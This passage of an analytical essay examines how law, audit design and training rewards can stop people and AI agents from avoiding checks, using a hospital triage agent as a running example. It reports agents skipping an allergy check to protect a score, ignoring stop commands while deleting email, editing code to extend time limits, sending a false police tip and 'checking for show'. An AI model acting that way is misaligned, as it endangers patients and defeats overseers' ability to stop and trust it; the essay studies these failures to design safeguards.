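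In the hospital's case, a court would look at what the agent's score rewarded, whether the agent predicted allergy conflicts before it skipped the page, and whether the software could have required the agent to open it. The diagram might lead to the developer who chose the score, the hospital that launched the agent without a compulsory check, and the manager who switched off the alerts.

An agent that skips a check because it can already predict the result, as Malenfant's model did, could look much like one that skips it to protect its score if the court has only a log. Models' own explanations are also unreliable. But unlike a human defendant, an agent can be given the same decision again, with the same allergy page and a different consequence for finding a conflict. An expert witness could run that test if the developer had kept the version of the model that the hospital was using at the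 time.

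## Liability rules that make looking safer than not looking

Willful blindness is hard to prove because a court has to work out, after the harm, what someone suspected and why they didn't look. Lawmakers can write rules that depend less on those questions.

### Starting the duty before anyone knows

A duty to report an accident usually starts when somebody learns of it, which gives a company a reason not to learn. A law can instead start the duty when a reasonably careful company would have known. The federal HIPAA rules on medical privacy in the US already do this. A hospital has at most 60 days from discovering a data breach to notify the affected patients, and a breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital would have known of it by using reasonable diligence. A hospital that never reads its access logs can therefore miss the deadline before anyone there has heard of the breach.

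Three recent laws on reporting AI incidents don't go that far. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same group and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers providers of "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is used for.

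| Law | What starts the clock | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Establishing that the system caused a serious incident or probably did, or at the latest becoming "aware" of the incident | Immediately, and within 15 days of becoming aware |

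California's wording gives developers the most room to avoid looking. If staff have seen an alarming log but haven't finished analyzing it, the developer can argue that it hasn't discovered anything yet. Under New York's wording, a developer that has the relevant facts can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw the conclusion. But somebody still has to learn the facts, so a log that nobody opens doesn't trigger the deadline in either state.

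The European rule is stricter when someone has died. The provider must then report as soon as it suspects its system was responsible, and within 10 days of becoming aware of the incident. After reporting any serious incident, it must investigate without delay. A provider can still remain unaware if its customers don't tell it what happened. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's draft guidance gives an organization that uses a system 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident, but the 24 hours start only when the organization identifies the incident.

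Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how much can depend on when a reporting deadline starts. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) writes that the company seems to have found the incident only when it went back through its agents' logs. A deadline that ran from discovery would not have counted the months before that search. The tip probably wouldn't have been reportable under SB 53 anyway, because most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Kahn also reports that the White House responded by ordering frontier AI companies to disclose any such incidents they knew of, so a company that had never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose.

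The main objection to a "should have known" rule is that nobody can say exactly when a company should have known. Missed signs look obvious after an accident, and a developer with 72 hours to report might protect itself by sending the regulator every odd log entry. A law could reduce the uncertainty by naming the sources that count. It might treat a developer as knowing the contents of an employee's written warning or an automated alert one week after receiving it. That would set a definite date, but it would reward companies that collected fewer warnings unless the law also required them to monitor their systems.

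Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act gives injured people no right to sue over violations, and according to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. A company worried about a lawsuit may therefore find it cheaper to report late and risk the penalty.

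### Requiring the check

If the law requires a test, a company that skips it has broken the law even if its system turns out to be harmless. The regulator only has to show that the company didn't run the test. In the hospital manager's calculation, this liability is the penalty for skipping.

The EU AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, which include software for ranking emergency patients. Providers must test these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Organizations that use them, such as the hospital, must assign competent overseers, monitor how the systems perform and keep logs.

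These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives a standards committee time to specify how providers can comply. A provider that follows the published standards will then be presumed to have met the Act's requirements.

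The postponement also makes it doubtful that the reporting duty in Article 73 binds anyone yet. Under Article 113 of the amended EU AI Act, the Act as a whole has applied since August 2, 2026, and Article 73 isn't among the listed exceptions. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed.

The European Union's amendments will make it harder for company lawyers to block bias studies on privacy grounds, a common reason for not checking. They let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They also extend this permission to other AI developers and to organizations that use AI, but the text adds that this "does not create any obligation" for them to look for bias, so those that would rather not know can still decline.

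The amendments also make it more likely that someone will notice a skipped check. The EU's AI Office now handles enforcement for many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and order a company to preserve documents. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

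SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly make it safer for developers to check for risks than to avoid checking. They require large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize the results when they release a new model. But developers write their own frameworks, and a developer that skips a demanding test it promised can break the law, so vague promises carry less legal risk.

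Even a detailed requirement can produce checks that reveal nothing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that SB 53 and the EU AI Act call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. A European code of practice for the most capable models calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI model can fail in too many settings to make such a list. A developer could therefore choose a test it expected to pass. Pentalpha did something similar when it paid for a patent search without telling the lawyer that it had copied a rival's fryer.

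The obvious response is to let someone other than the developer choose the test. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and give government officials or independent firms the power to make sure they do it well. Outside evaluators now depend on AI companies for access to the models, so they have reason not to upset the companies. A legal right of access would end that dependence, but many of the evaluators' staff would still be former employees of those companies.

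### Strict liability and its limits

Kahn illustrates strict liability with a tiger's owner, who in many places has to compensate anyone the tiger injures, no matter how careful the owner was. If the hospital had to pay the same amount for every patient its system harmed, leaving an audit unread would no longer reduce what it owed.

The EU has a rule of this kind for defective products, and a revised directive explicitly extends it to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people will have to prove a defect but not carelessness. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. However, the directive generally lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company can't create this defense by not testing, because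 the defense depends on what was knowable rather than what the company knew. But AI developers hold much of the knowledge about their own systems, so they could limit what anyone is able to know by doing less research.

A German court also ruled in June that Google was liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defense that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Schneier argues that companies should be liable for AI agents as they are for employees, since otherwise they would profit from replacing people with software to avoid blame.

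Strict liability for AI developers gained support in the US in autumn 2026, after the disclosures about agents that had acted on real websites. Kahn's article mentions three objections to it: it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The open-source objection is understandable because a developer that gives a model away can't monitor how people use it or charge them for the risk. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a separate bipartisan push to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when the models are misused.

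The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, a position Ramakrishnan sets out and disputes. Under negligence, an injured person must identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil argues that this is impossible if the harm came from behavior nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. Even if the developer wrongly skipped a test, the injured person must still show that the test would have prevented the injury. A developer that never ran the test can reply that no one knows what it would have found.

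Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find it careless to release a dangerous model at all. A Pennsylvania court took that view of drugs when the manufacturer knows, or should know, that they are too harmful for anyone to use. Courts also often require less proof of causation once carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

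For a catastrophe, strict liability is limited by what the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose between three safety programs:

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
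| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The last column counts only the $5 billion the developer can lose, so the basic program is the cheapest. If it had to pay for the whole catastrophe, the totals would be $2.01 billion, $1.05 billion and $400 million, and the developer would choose the comprehensive program.

Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence can do better, because a careful developer might escape liability. The figures only partly support this. If a court would excuse a developer that had adopted the advanced program, that program would cost the developer $50 million in all, and it would upgrade. If the court would excuse only the comprehensive program, upgrading would cost $200 million to avoid a total of $60 million, so the developer would keep the basic one. Neither rule gets this developer to the level of safety that the danger justifies, but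 a requirement enforced before release could.

Knowledge still matters under strict liability, because juries could award punitive damages for knowing harm and might also award more for pain and suffering. The sanction for knowing harm, K, would therefore stay above the sanction for unknowing harm, N, unless lawmakers abolished these awards. Ramakrishnan opposes abolishing them because ordinary compensation is often too low to encourage proper care.

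### When not testing destroys the victim's case

Either kind of liability requires proof that the product caused the harm. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that this requirement rewards chemical makers for not testing. A person with cancer can't win a lawsuit without scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do the long-term studies, and if it doesn't do them, the case may fail.

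Switching to strict liability can strengthen this incentive. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to study its product, a study raised injured customers' chance of proving their case from 10 to 40 percent and added $6 million to the company's expected costs. Suppose those are the chances of proving that the product caused the harm, which is all that strict liability requires. If customers also had to prove carelessness, and succeeded half the time, the study would add only $3 million, half as much as under strict liability. This assumes that the study doesn't affect customers' chance of proving carelessness, though in practice it might.

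Wagner's argument applies to AI when a harm has many possible causes and the developer holds most of the evidence. For example, a family would find it hard to show that a chatbot worsened a relative's mental illness. A developer that studied thousands of conversations might find a pattern that no single family could, and the finding would help every family that sued.

A developer can also make harm untraceable through the way it releases a model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log what they do. Ramakrishnan points out that if the developer publishes the model's weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attackers used. The developer would at least risk a finding under negligence that publishing the weights was careless. Carelessness doesn't matter under strict liability, so the developer could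 face less legal risk by choosing the more dangerous release.

The argument is much weaker when the harm is easy to trace to its source. If an AI agent breaks into a company's website, the company may have records of the intrusion even if the developer kept none. If the hospital's agent admits a patient who then reacts to a drug listed on the allergy page, the patient's own file may be enough evidence.

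Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof onto manufacturers that hadn't done basic safety testing. If an AI developer had skipped such tests, a court would presume that its product caused an injury of a kind it could plausibly cause, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Skipping tests would therefore make the developer easier to sue. Developers might have to pay for some harm they hadn't caused, particularly common conditions such as depression. A court could limit this by applying the presumption only to the kinds of harm that the missing test was meant to detect.

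Ramakrishnan suggests several other penalties. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or hadn't employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for not having employed such investigators. In the hospital example, an extra penalty of just over 150 for harm caused without reading the audit would be enough to make the manager read it. But an injured person would first have to trace the harm and win the case, so extra damages don't help where Wagner's problem is most severe. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone would be enough.

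### When compulsory publication discourages testing

Requiring companies to publish what their safety tests find can lead them to test less, as the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

Suppose, for example, that a new triage system is equally likely to be reliable or risky, and its maker can find out which by running a test that costs 10. Hospitals would pay 100 for a system they knew to be reliable, 40 for one they knew to be risky and 70 for an untested one. If the maker has to publish any result, it would earn an average of 60 by testing (70 from the sale minus 10 for the test), compared with 70 by not testing.

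If publication is voluntary, the maker can test, advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. As long as hospitals pay 70 for a system with no published result, testing earns (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 70) − 10 = 75, compared with 70 for not testing. Hospitals would eventually suspect makers that published nothing. If they assumed the worst and paid only 40, testing would earn 60 and not testing 40, so the maker would have an even stronger reason to test. In this example, hospitals learn more when publication is voluntary than when it is required, even though the voluntary rule looks more lenient.

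In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing is too expensive for some companies, so buyers can't tell whether a silent company found something bad or never looked. Companies then test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, but they hide some of the bad results, so either rule may turn out better overall. The same trade-off arises under negligence. Under strict liability, the two rules are equivalent in the model because buyers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is. That is an argument for strict liability where compensation is complete, which it can't be for someone who has died.

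The result applies to AI when testing is optional, publication is compulsory and customers don't penalize untested products. It applies less to New York City's hiring law, which requires the bias audit as well as its publication, although employers that decide they are exempt avoid both. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall in between, because large developers have to publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their own frameworks and send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that wrote a shorter framework and conducted fewer assessments would have fewer bad results to share. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to say whether developers are doing this.

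The straightforward remedy is to require companies to run the test and publish the results. Where lawmakers don't know which tests to require, they could let companies keep early results confidential for a fixed period while the companies fix the problems they find.

### Protecting people who look

A safe harbor makes looking less dangerous by limiting how others can use the results. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, has contained one since 1996, called the self-test privilege. A lender can test whether it is treating applicants unlawfully, and neither rejected applicants nor government agencies can use the results against it. The lender must take corrective action if the test shows that a violation probably occurred. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them to defend itself. Because the privilege is in the statute,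 a regulator can't withdraw it alone.

The privilege covers only tests that create new information, as when a bank sends in pairs of actors who pose as similar applicants of different races. A bank that analyzes its existing loan files by race gets no protection. For a bank using AI, feeding invented applications into the model might qualify, while comparing the model's past decisions probably wouldn't. This distinction is awkward because past decisions show how the system treated real people.

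The privilege hides evidence from people who may have suffered discrimination, which is the best objection to it. Without protection, though, the lender might never have run the test, and applicants would have had no results to use. Applicants can still obtain the ordinary loan files because the privilege doesn't cover them, and this access is a good reason to keep those files outside it.

A similar privilege for AI safety tests would change only some decisions. It could remove most of the $6 million that a study added to the company's expected costs, because injured customers couldn't use the findings. It wouldn't get the hospital manager to open the audit, because the manager doesn't want to lose the launch, and any sensible privilege would require the hospital to fix the problem first.

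In the EU, a platform that hosts other people's posts generally isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it has to act quickly or lose that protection, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to search. In 1995, an American court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, exposing it to liability for users' posts, partly because it policed its message boards. Congress responded with Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post.

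Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service doesn't lose its protection from liability solely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. The Act has applied in full since February 2024, and the AI amendments of July 2026 rely on it to identify the largest platforms.

Article 7 gives only limited protection. It prevents the search itself from counting against a service, but a service that finds an illegal post then knows about it and has to act. That duty is reasonable for posts, which a platform can delete in seconds, but an AI developer may need months to correct a dangerous tendency it discovers in its model. A useful safe harbor would therefore have to specify what the developer can keep running in the meantime.

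Article 7 probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's own answers either, since it protects services that host material supplied by others. The German court treated Google's summaries as the company's own expression. Developers would need a separate law with carefully chosen conditions. If it protected any company that had run a test, companies could choose easy tests. Protecting only companies that had fixed every problem they found wouldn't help a company that feared finding one it couldn't fix.

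### Directors who never set up a monitoring system

Company law can address ignorance among directors. Many US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court explained that directors can be personally liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board. Later decisions added that directors who have such a system can be liable for consciously ignoring its reports.

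*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how the rule works. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in its plants, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the shareholder who sued alleged that none had reached the board. The board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing the subject. Blue Bell pointed out that it had complied with government inspections and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and the directors had allegedly made no effort to monitor it. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

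The decision reverses the usual advantage of having nothing in writing. The shareholder had obtained the company's records, and the main evidence was that the board's minutes did not mention food safety. A 2025 change to Delaware law narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before suing, but they can still ask for board minutes.

These cases are very hard to win because shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith. The *Caremark* decision itself described the theory as possibly the most difficult in corporation law. A board with a mediocre reporting system will usually avoid liability. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, not to the people it injured. And once reports start arriving, directors can be liable for ignoring them, so a board may prefer a system that produces few reports.

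Still, a board can satisfy the rule with little effort, and the rule gives lawyers a reason to recommend monitoring when they might otherwise advise against it. For a company that sells mainly AI models, the safety of those models seems as central as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Delaware courts have been more willing to hold directors responsible for failing to monitor compliance with the law than for misjudging business risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act may therefore matter beyond their modest penalties, because they create legal duties that a board has to oversee.

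### Comparing the rules

The right rule depends on why someone benefits from not looking. A compulsory check suits the hospital manager, who wants to keep a launch on schedule. A legal privilege or a shifted burden of proof suits a company that fears a check would produce evidence for people it has already harmed. For a catastrophe that no company could pay for, only rules that apply before the harm occurs are likely to work.

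| Rule | Does ignorance still pay? | What does it cost careful actors? | What does someone have to prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report once a company knows | Yes | Little | That the company knew of the incident, or of facts pointing to it |
| Duty to report once it should have known | Less, if a regulator can find the incident independently | Monitoring and some needless reports | What a diligent company would have noticed, and when |
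| Compulsory check | Rarely, if inspections are likely and the test is informative | Testing, even when the system is safe | That the check is missing or inadequate |
| Strict liability | Yes, if the harm is hard to trace or exceeds the company's assets | Compensation for accidents that care couldn't prevent | That the system caused the harm and, in product cases, was defective |
| Presumption against companies that didn't test | Much less | Basic testing | That the company skipped the test and the injury is of a plausible kind |
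| Compulsory publication of optional tests | Yes, sometimes more than before | Lost sales after a bad result | That the company has an unpublished result |
| Protection for voluntary tests | Yes, if the finding would stop a launch | Correcting what they find | That the test qualifies and the company is correcting the problem |
| Directors' duty to monitor | Not for a board with no system, but often for one with a weak system | Regular reports and board time | That directors acted in bad faith |

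## Arranging oversight and training so that checks are made

Whoever sets up the review of an AI system can decide what reviewers see, how they are paid and what happens when they find a problem, but can't change liability law. The order of the steps matters, because auditing reviewers is pointless if they have no time to read and no power to stop anything.

### Show the finding by default

The best-supported step is to show reviewers troublesome information automatically instead of making them click to see it. Vu, in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that in the meta-analysis of moral wiggle room experiments, 55 percent of participants chose altruistically when the effects of their choices were visible, compared with 39 percent when they had to click to see them. But 45 percent still chose selfishly when the effects were visible, so showing reviewers a finding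 doesn't guarantee that they will act on it.

Nobody can take in everything an agent does, so someone has to choose what to show. Passi and Singh recommend a few cues that would reveal a serious failure while there is still time to intervene. In the laboratory they observed, one task was to label a fly's leg as planted or swinging at each moment. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. The hospital's equivalent might be one line on the approval screen that shows the prescribed drug next to the patient's recorded allergies.

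A cue reveals only some failures. For example, the laboratory uses one programming language that numbers items from zero and another that numbers them from one. An agent that overlooked this could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look right.

Showing reviewers too many warnings can also lead them to stop checking. Suppose the hospital's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, ten of which are harmful. The software flags nine of the harmful decisions and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would get about 59 warnings a day, about 50 of them false, and would probably start dismissing them. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful decisions. The hospital could instead interrupt reviewers only for possible severe harm and put the other warnings in a daily summary.

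### Pay for the check, whatever it finds

A reviewer who loses a bonus when a launch is delayed has a reason not to check. Similarly, the loan officers in Chan's study opened fewer explanations when their pay depended on repayment. The strongest field evidence for changing such incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors but could choose and pay them directly.

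Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors received about 24,000 rupees on average for work that cost about 40,000 to do in full. Many probably skipped some measurements. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent.

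The researchers moved 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new audit system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, and auditors knew this could happen but not when. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

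The researchers introduced these changes together, so nobody can tell how much the pay contributed. The trial also measured false reporting, which isn't quite the same as avoidance. An auditor who took a reading and reported a lower one was lying, but one who never took the reading may have preferred not to know, or just saved the expense.

AI companies or hospitals could pay into a similar pool, which would assign outside testers and pay them the same amount whether a system passed or failed. Reviewers within the hospital shouldn't report to the manager responsible for the launch, and their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the launch date. The hospital also has to budget for the full cost of checking, since the new fee in Gujarat was almost twice the old one.

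### Give reviewers time and a stop button that works

If it takes two minutes to read the reasons for an AI decision, 300 approvals take ten hours. A hospital that expects a nurse to finish them in an eight-hour shift has in effect decided that the nurse will approve some without reading the reasons. The hospital can instead hire more reviewers or require approval only where a mistake would be serious.

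Passi and Singh advise organizations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. They base this advice on fieldwork, which can show how oversight breaks down but not how much each remedy would help.

Formal authority to stop an AI agent is useless if the agent keeps running after it is told to stop. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email. The agent started deleting messages in bulk. She sent it several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she shut the program down by hand. The hospital should test its stop button before launch and after each major update.

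The hospital should also make stopping less of a burden for the person who does it. A colleague could take over the paperwork and the repair, and the hospital could count a justified stop as completed work.

### Record what people open, and have someone else look

Many systems record approvals, but Huang points out that a record of 47 approvals may show nothing about their outcomes. A more useful log would list, for each decision, which pages the reviewer opened and for how long, what they approved, and what happened afterward. If the log showed that nurses approved 60 percent of rankings without opening the page that gives the reasons, the hospital could at least ask why.

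Such a log can discourage people from opening files, so the hospital should promise in writing that reviewers who read a file and miss something in good faith will face no harsher punishment than those who never opened it. The hospital can't guarantee that a court will follow the same rule.

Someone outside the reviewer's department should then recheck a random sample of cases, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. More frequent auditing may not be enough. In a separate part of that trial, researchers raised the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants from roughly two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers suspect that too many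 steps separated the inspections from any penalty. If the hospital's auditor finds that nurses are skipping the page of reasons, someone has to be responsible for acting on it.

### Plant known errors among the real cases

A log can show that a reviewer opened a file, but not whether they read it. The hospital can test this by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewer reports.

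Airports do this with threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it was a fake.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied about 1.2 million of these fake threat images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. When a screener's score was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high. Scores on fakes therefore predict performance on real items. But screeners caught a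 larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean someone would catch 90 percent of real threats.

Suppose the hospital plants wrong urgency rankings in 20 of the files a nurse reviews. A careful nurse opens every file and catches 90 percent of the errors. A second nurse is equally skilled but opens a random half of the files, and so catches each planted error with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If p is the chance of catching each error and the catches are independent, the chance of catching exactly k of the 20 is:

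[20! / (k!(20 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

Adding this up for every k from 15 to 20 gives the chance of catching at least 15:

| Files opened | Chance of catching each error | Average number caught | Chance of catching at least 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 18 | 0.99 |
| 80 percent | 0.72 | 14.4 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.45 | 9 | 0.006 |

With a pass mark of 15, the test easily separates the careful nurse from the one who skips half the files, but a nurse who skips one file in five has an even chance of passing. More planted errors would help. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 82, the careful nurse would pass more than 99 percent of the time, and the nurse who skips one file in five would pass less than 2 percent of the time.

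The airport data also suggest that 20 planted errors are too few to rank nurses by, though the hospital could use them to spot extreme cases. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. By their formula, 20 images would give a reliability of only about 0.32. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took between 159 and 324 images. At the airport's rate of one fake in about 34 bags, a nurse would have to review roughly 690 files to encounter 20 planted errors.

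The hospital can't tell from the score why a nurse missed errors. A nurse who catches nine may have opened half the files, or opened them all and noticed 45 percent of the errors. The hospital can use the access log to distinguish these cases, but not to determine whether a nurse who left files unopened was overloaded, uninterested or afraid of what they contained. To find out the reason, it has to vary the workload and the consequences of finding a fault, as in the tests adapted from Chan's design.

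Planted errors have a weakness as a safeguard against strategic ignorance, because reporting one causes the reviewer almost no trouble. The system reveals that it was a test, so nobody has to delay anything. A nurse who could recognize the fakes could report every one, ignore the real problems and still get a perfect score. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Screeners at one airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

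The hospital could make fakes harder to recognize by copying errors from past cases, and could wait to reveal a fake until the nurse had begun the usual paperwork. It would also need to keep replacing the fakes. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, possibly because screeners had seen the same images before. If the nurse missed a fake, someone would have to withdraw it before other staff acted on it, for example by assigning a bed to the invented patient.

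### Make the check a fixed step for agents

The simplest remedy for an AI agent is to remove its choice about whether to check. The software around the hospital agent could fetch the allergy page before every admission and, if the page lists the prescribed drug, block the admission until a doctor approves it. The agent must not be able to alter that software. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from the company Sakana AI that ran into time limits on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limits.

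Asking an agent whether it has checked is a weaker safeguard. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave open models puzzles in which they had to gather clues before answering, such as lifting cups to find a hidden object. The software refused each first answer and asked the model to check whether it had enough evidence. This improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on simulated household tasks. But on the cup puzzle and similar tabletop puzzles, the models sought more evidence in only 2 to 17 percent of cases and otherwise repeated their answer. Wording may make some difference, since some models in Tafveez's experiments looked more often when the prompt described the check as an obligation.

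Agents can also have the information and fail to act on it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes agents that came across a ready-made solution to their task but didn't use it, apparently because they didn't recognize it as relevant. An automatic block on the admission would work even if the agent paid no attention to the allergy page.

### Score the agent so that looking pays

Designers can't foresee every check an agent will need, so training also has to make checking worthwhile. Suppose one patient in ten has an allergy conflict. The hospital could score its agent in three ways:

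| What the agent does | Reward admissions only | Also reward justified stops | Also penalize skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the page, finds no conflict, admits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the page, finds a conflict, calls a doctor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the page, finds a conflict, admits anyway | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Admits without opening the page | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| **Average for checking and stopping at conflicts** | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
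| **Average for skipping** | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Under the first scheme, skipping scores higher than checking. Rewarding justified stops makes the two scores equal, so training still wouldn't favor checking. The penalty for skipping makes checking score higher. It should apply even when the patient turns out to have no conflict, so that training doesn't reinforce lucky skips, and it should be at least as large as the penalty for a knowing violation. A needless call to a doctor should earn nothing, or the agent could get full marks by calling one for every patient. These numbers are invented, and developers would have to test whether training on such scores has the predicted effect.

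The scheme also doesn't charge the agent for looking. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, did charge for it when they trained a model to judge whether another agent had completed a task on a computer. The judge could decide from screenshots or first send a separate model to inspect the files and settings. Its scores were:

| Verdict | Without inspecting | After inspecting |
|---|---|---|
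| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

If q is the chance that a verdict based on screenshots is right, deciding at once scores 1.7q − 0.7 on average. An inspection that always revealed the truth would score 0.7, so inspecting scores higher only if q is below about 0.82. This scoring is reasonable for grading routine computer tasks, and training raised the judge's accuracy on desktop tasks from 74 to 82 percent. But the hospital agent can be 90 percent sure that a patient has no conflict without looking, so training it with the same scores would teach it not to open the allergy page. If a correct verdict scored 1.0 with or without inspection, a reliable check would never score worse than skipping it.

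These scores could also encourage checking for show, because any inspection reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict. A judge that inspected and learned nothing would earn q − 0.3. If q is below about 0.57, that is more than it would earn by deciding at once. Wang and colleagues' judge doesn't seem to have exploited this. While grading another model's training, it requested fewer inspections than an untrained version and was right more often.

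Other developers penalize empty activity. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes training that subtracts points when an agent keeps repeating a command, pauses for no reason or prints fixed text that neither inspects nor changes anything. That part of the score never adds points for taking a step, because an agent could then earn more by taking pointless ones. An agent could still open the allergy page and ignore it, so some training cases need a conflict that the agent would notice only by reading the page.

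### Reward evidence without rewarding endless checking

Ordinary training scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as a careful answer. Sin and colleagues instead scored each step by the evidence available at the time, using a simulator that worked out which answers were still possible given what the agent had seen. If the object could be under either of two cups, the agent lost points for answering, even correctly, but not for lifting another cup. The share of premature answers fell from 76–87 percent, depending on the model, to 44–46 percent. Two standard methods that rewarded only the final outcome lowered average accuracy by 1 and 5 percentage points.

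The method requires a simulator that can compute what every clue implies, and such a simulator is easier to build for a game with cups than for patients. The trained agents also sometimes kept going for too long. On the types of games used in training, they ended 19 percent of attempts without an answer, up from 7 percent. Almost all of these attempts were in Minesweeper, where further steps had often stopped revealing anything.

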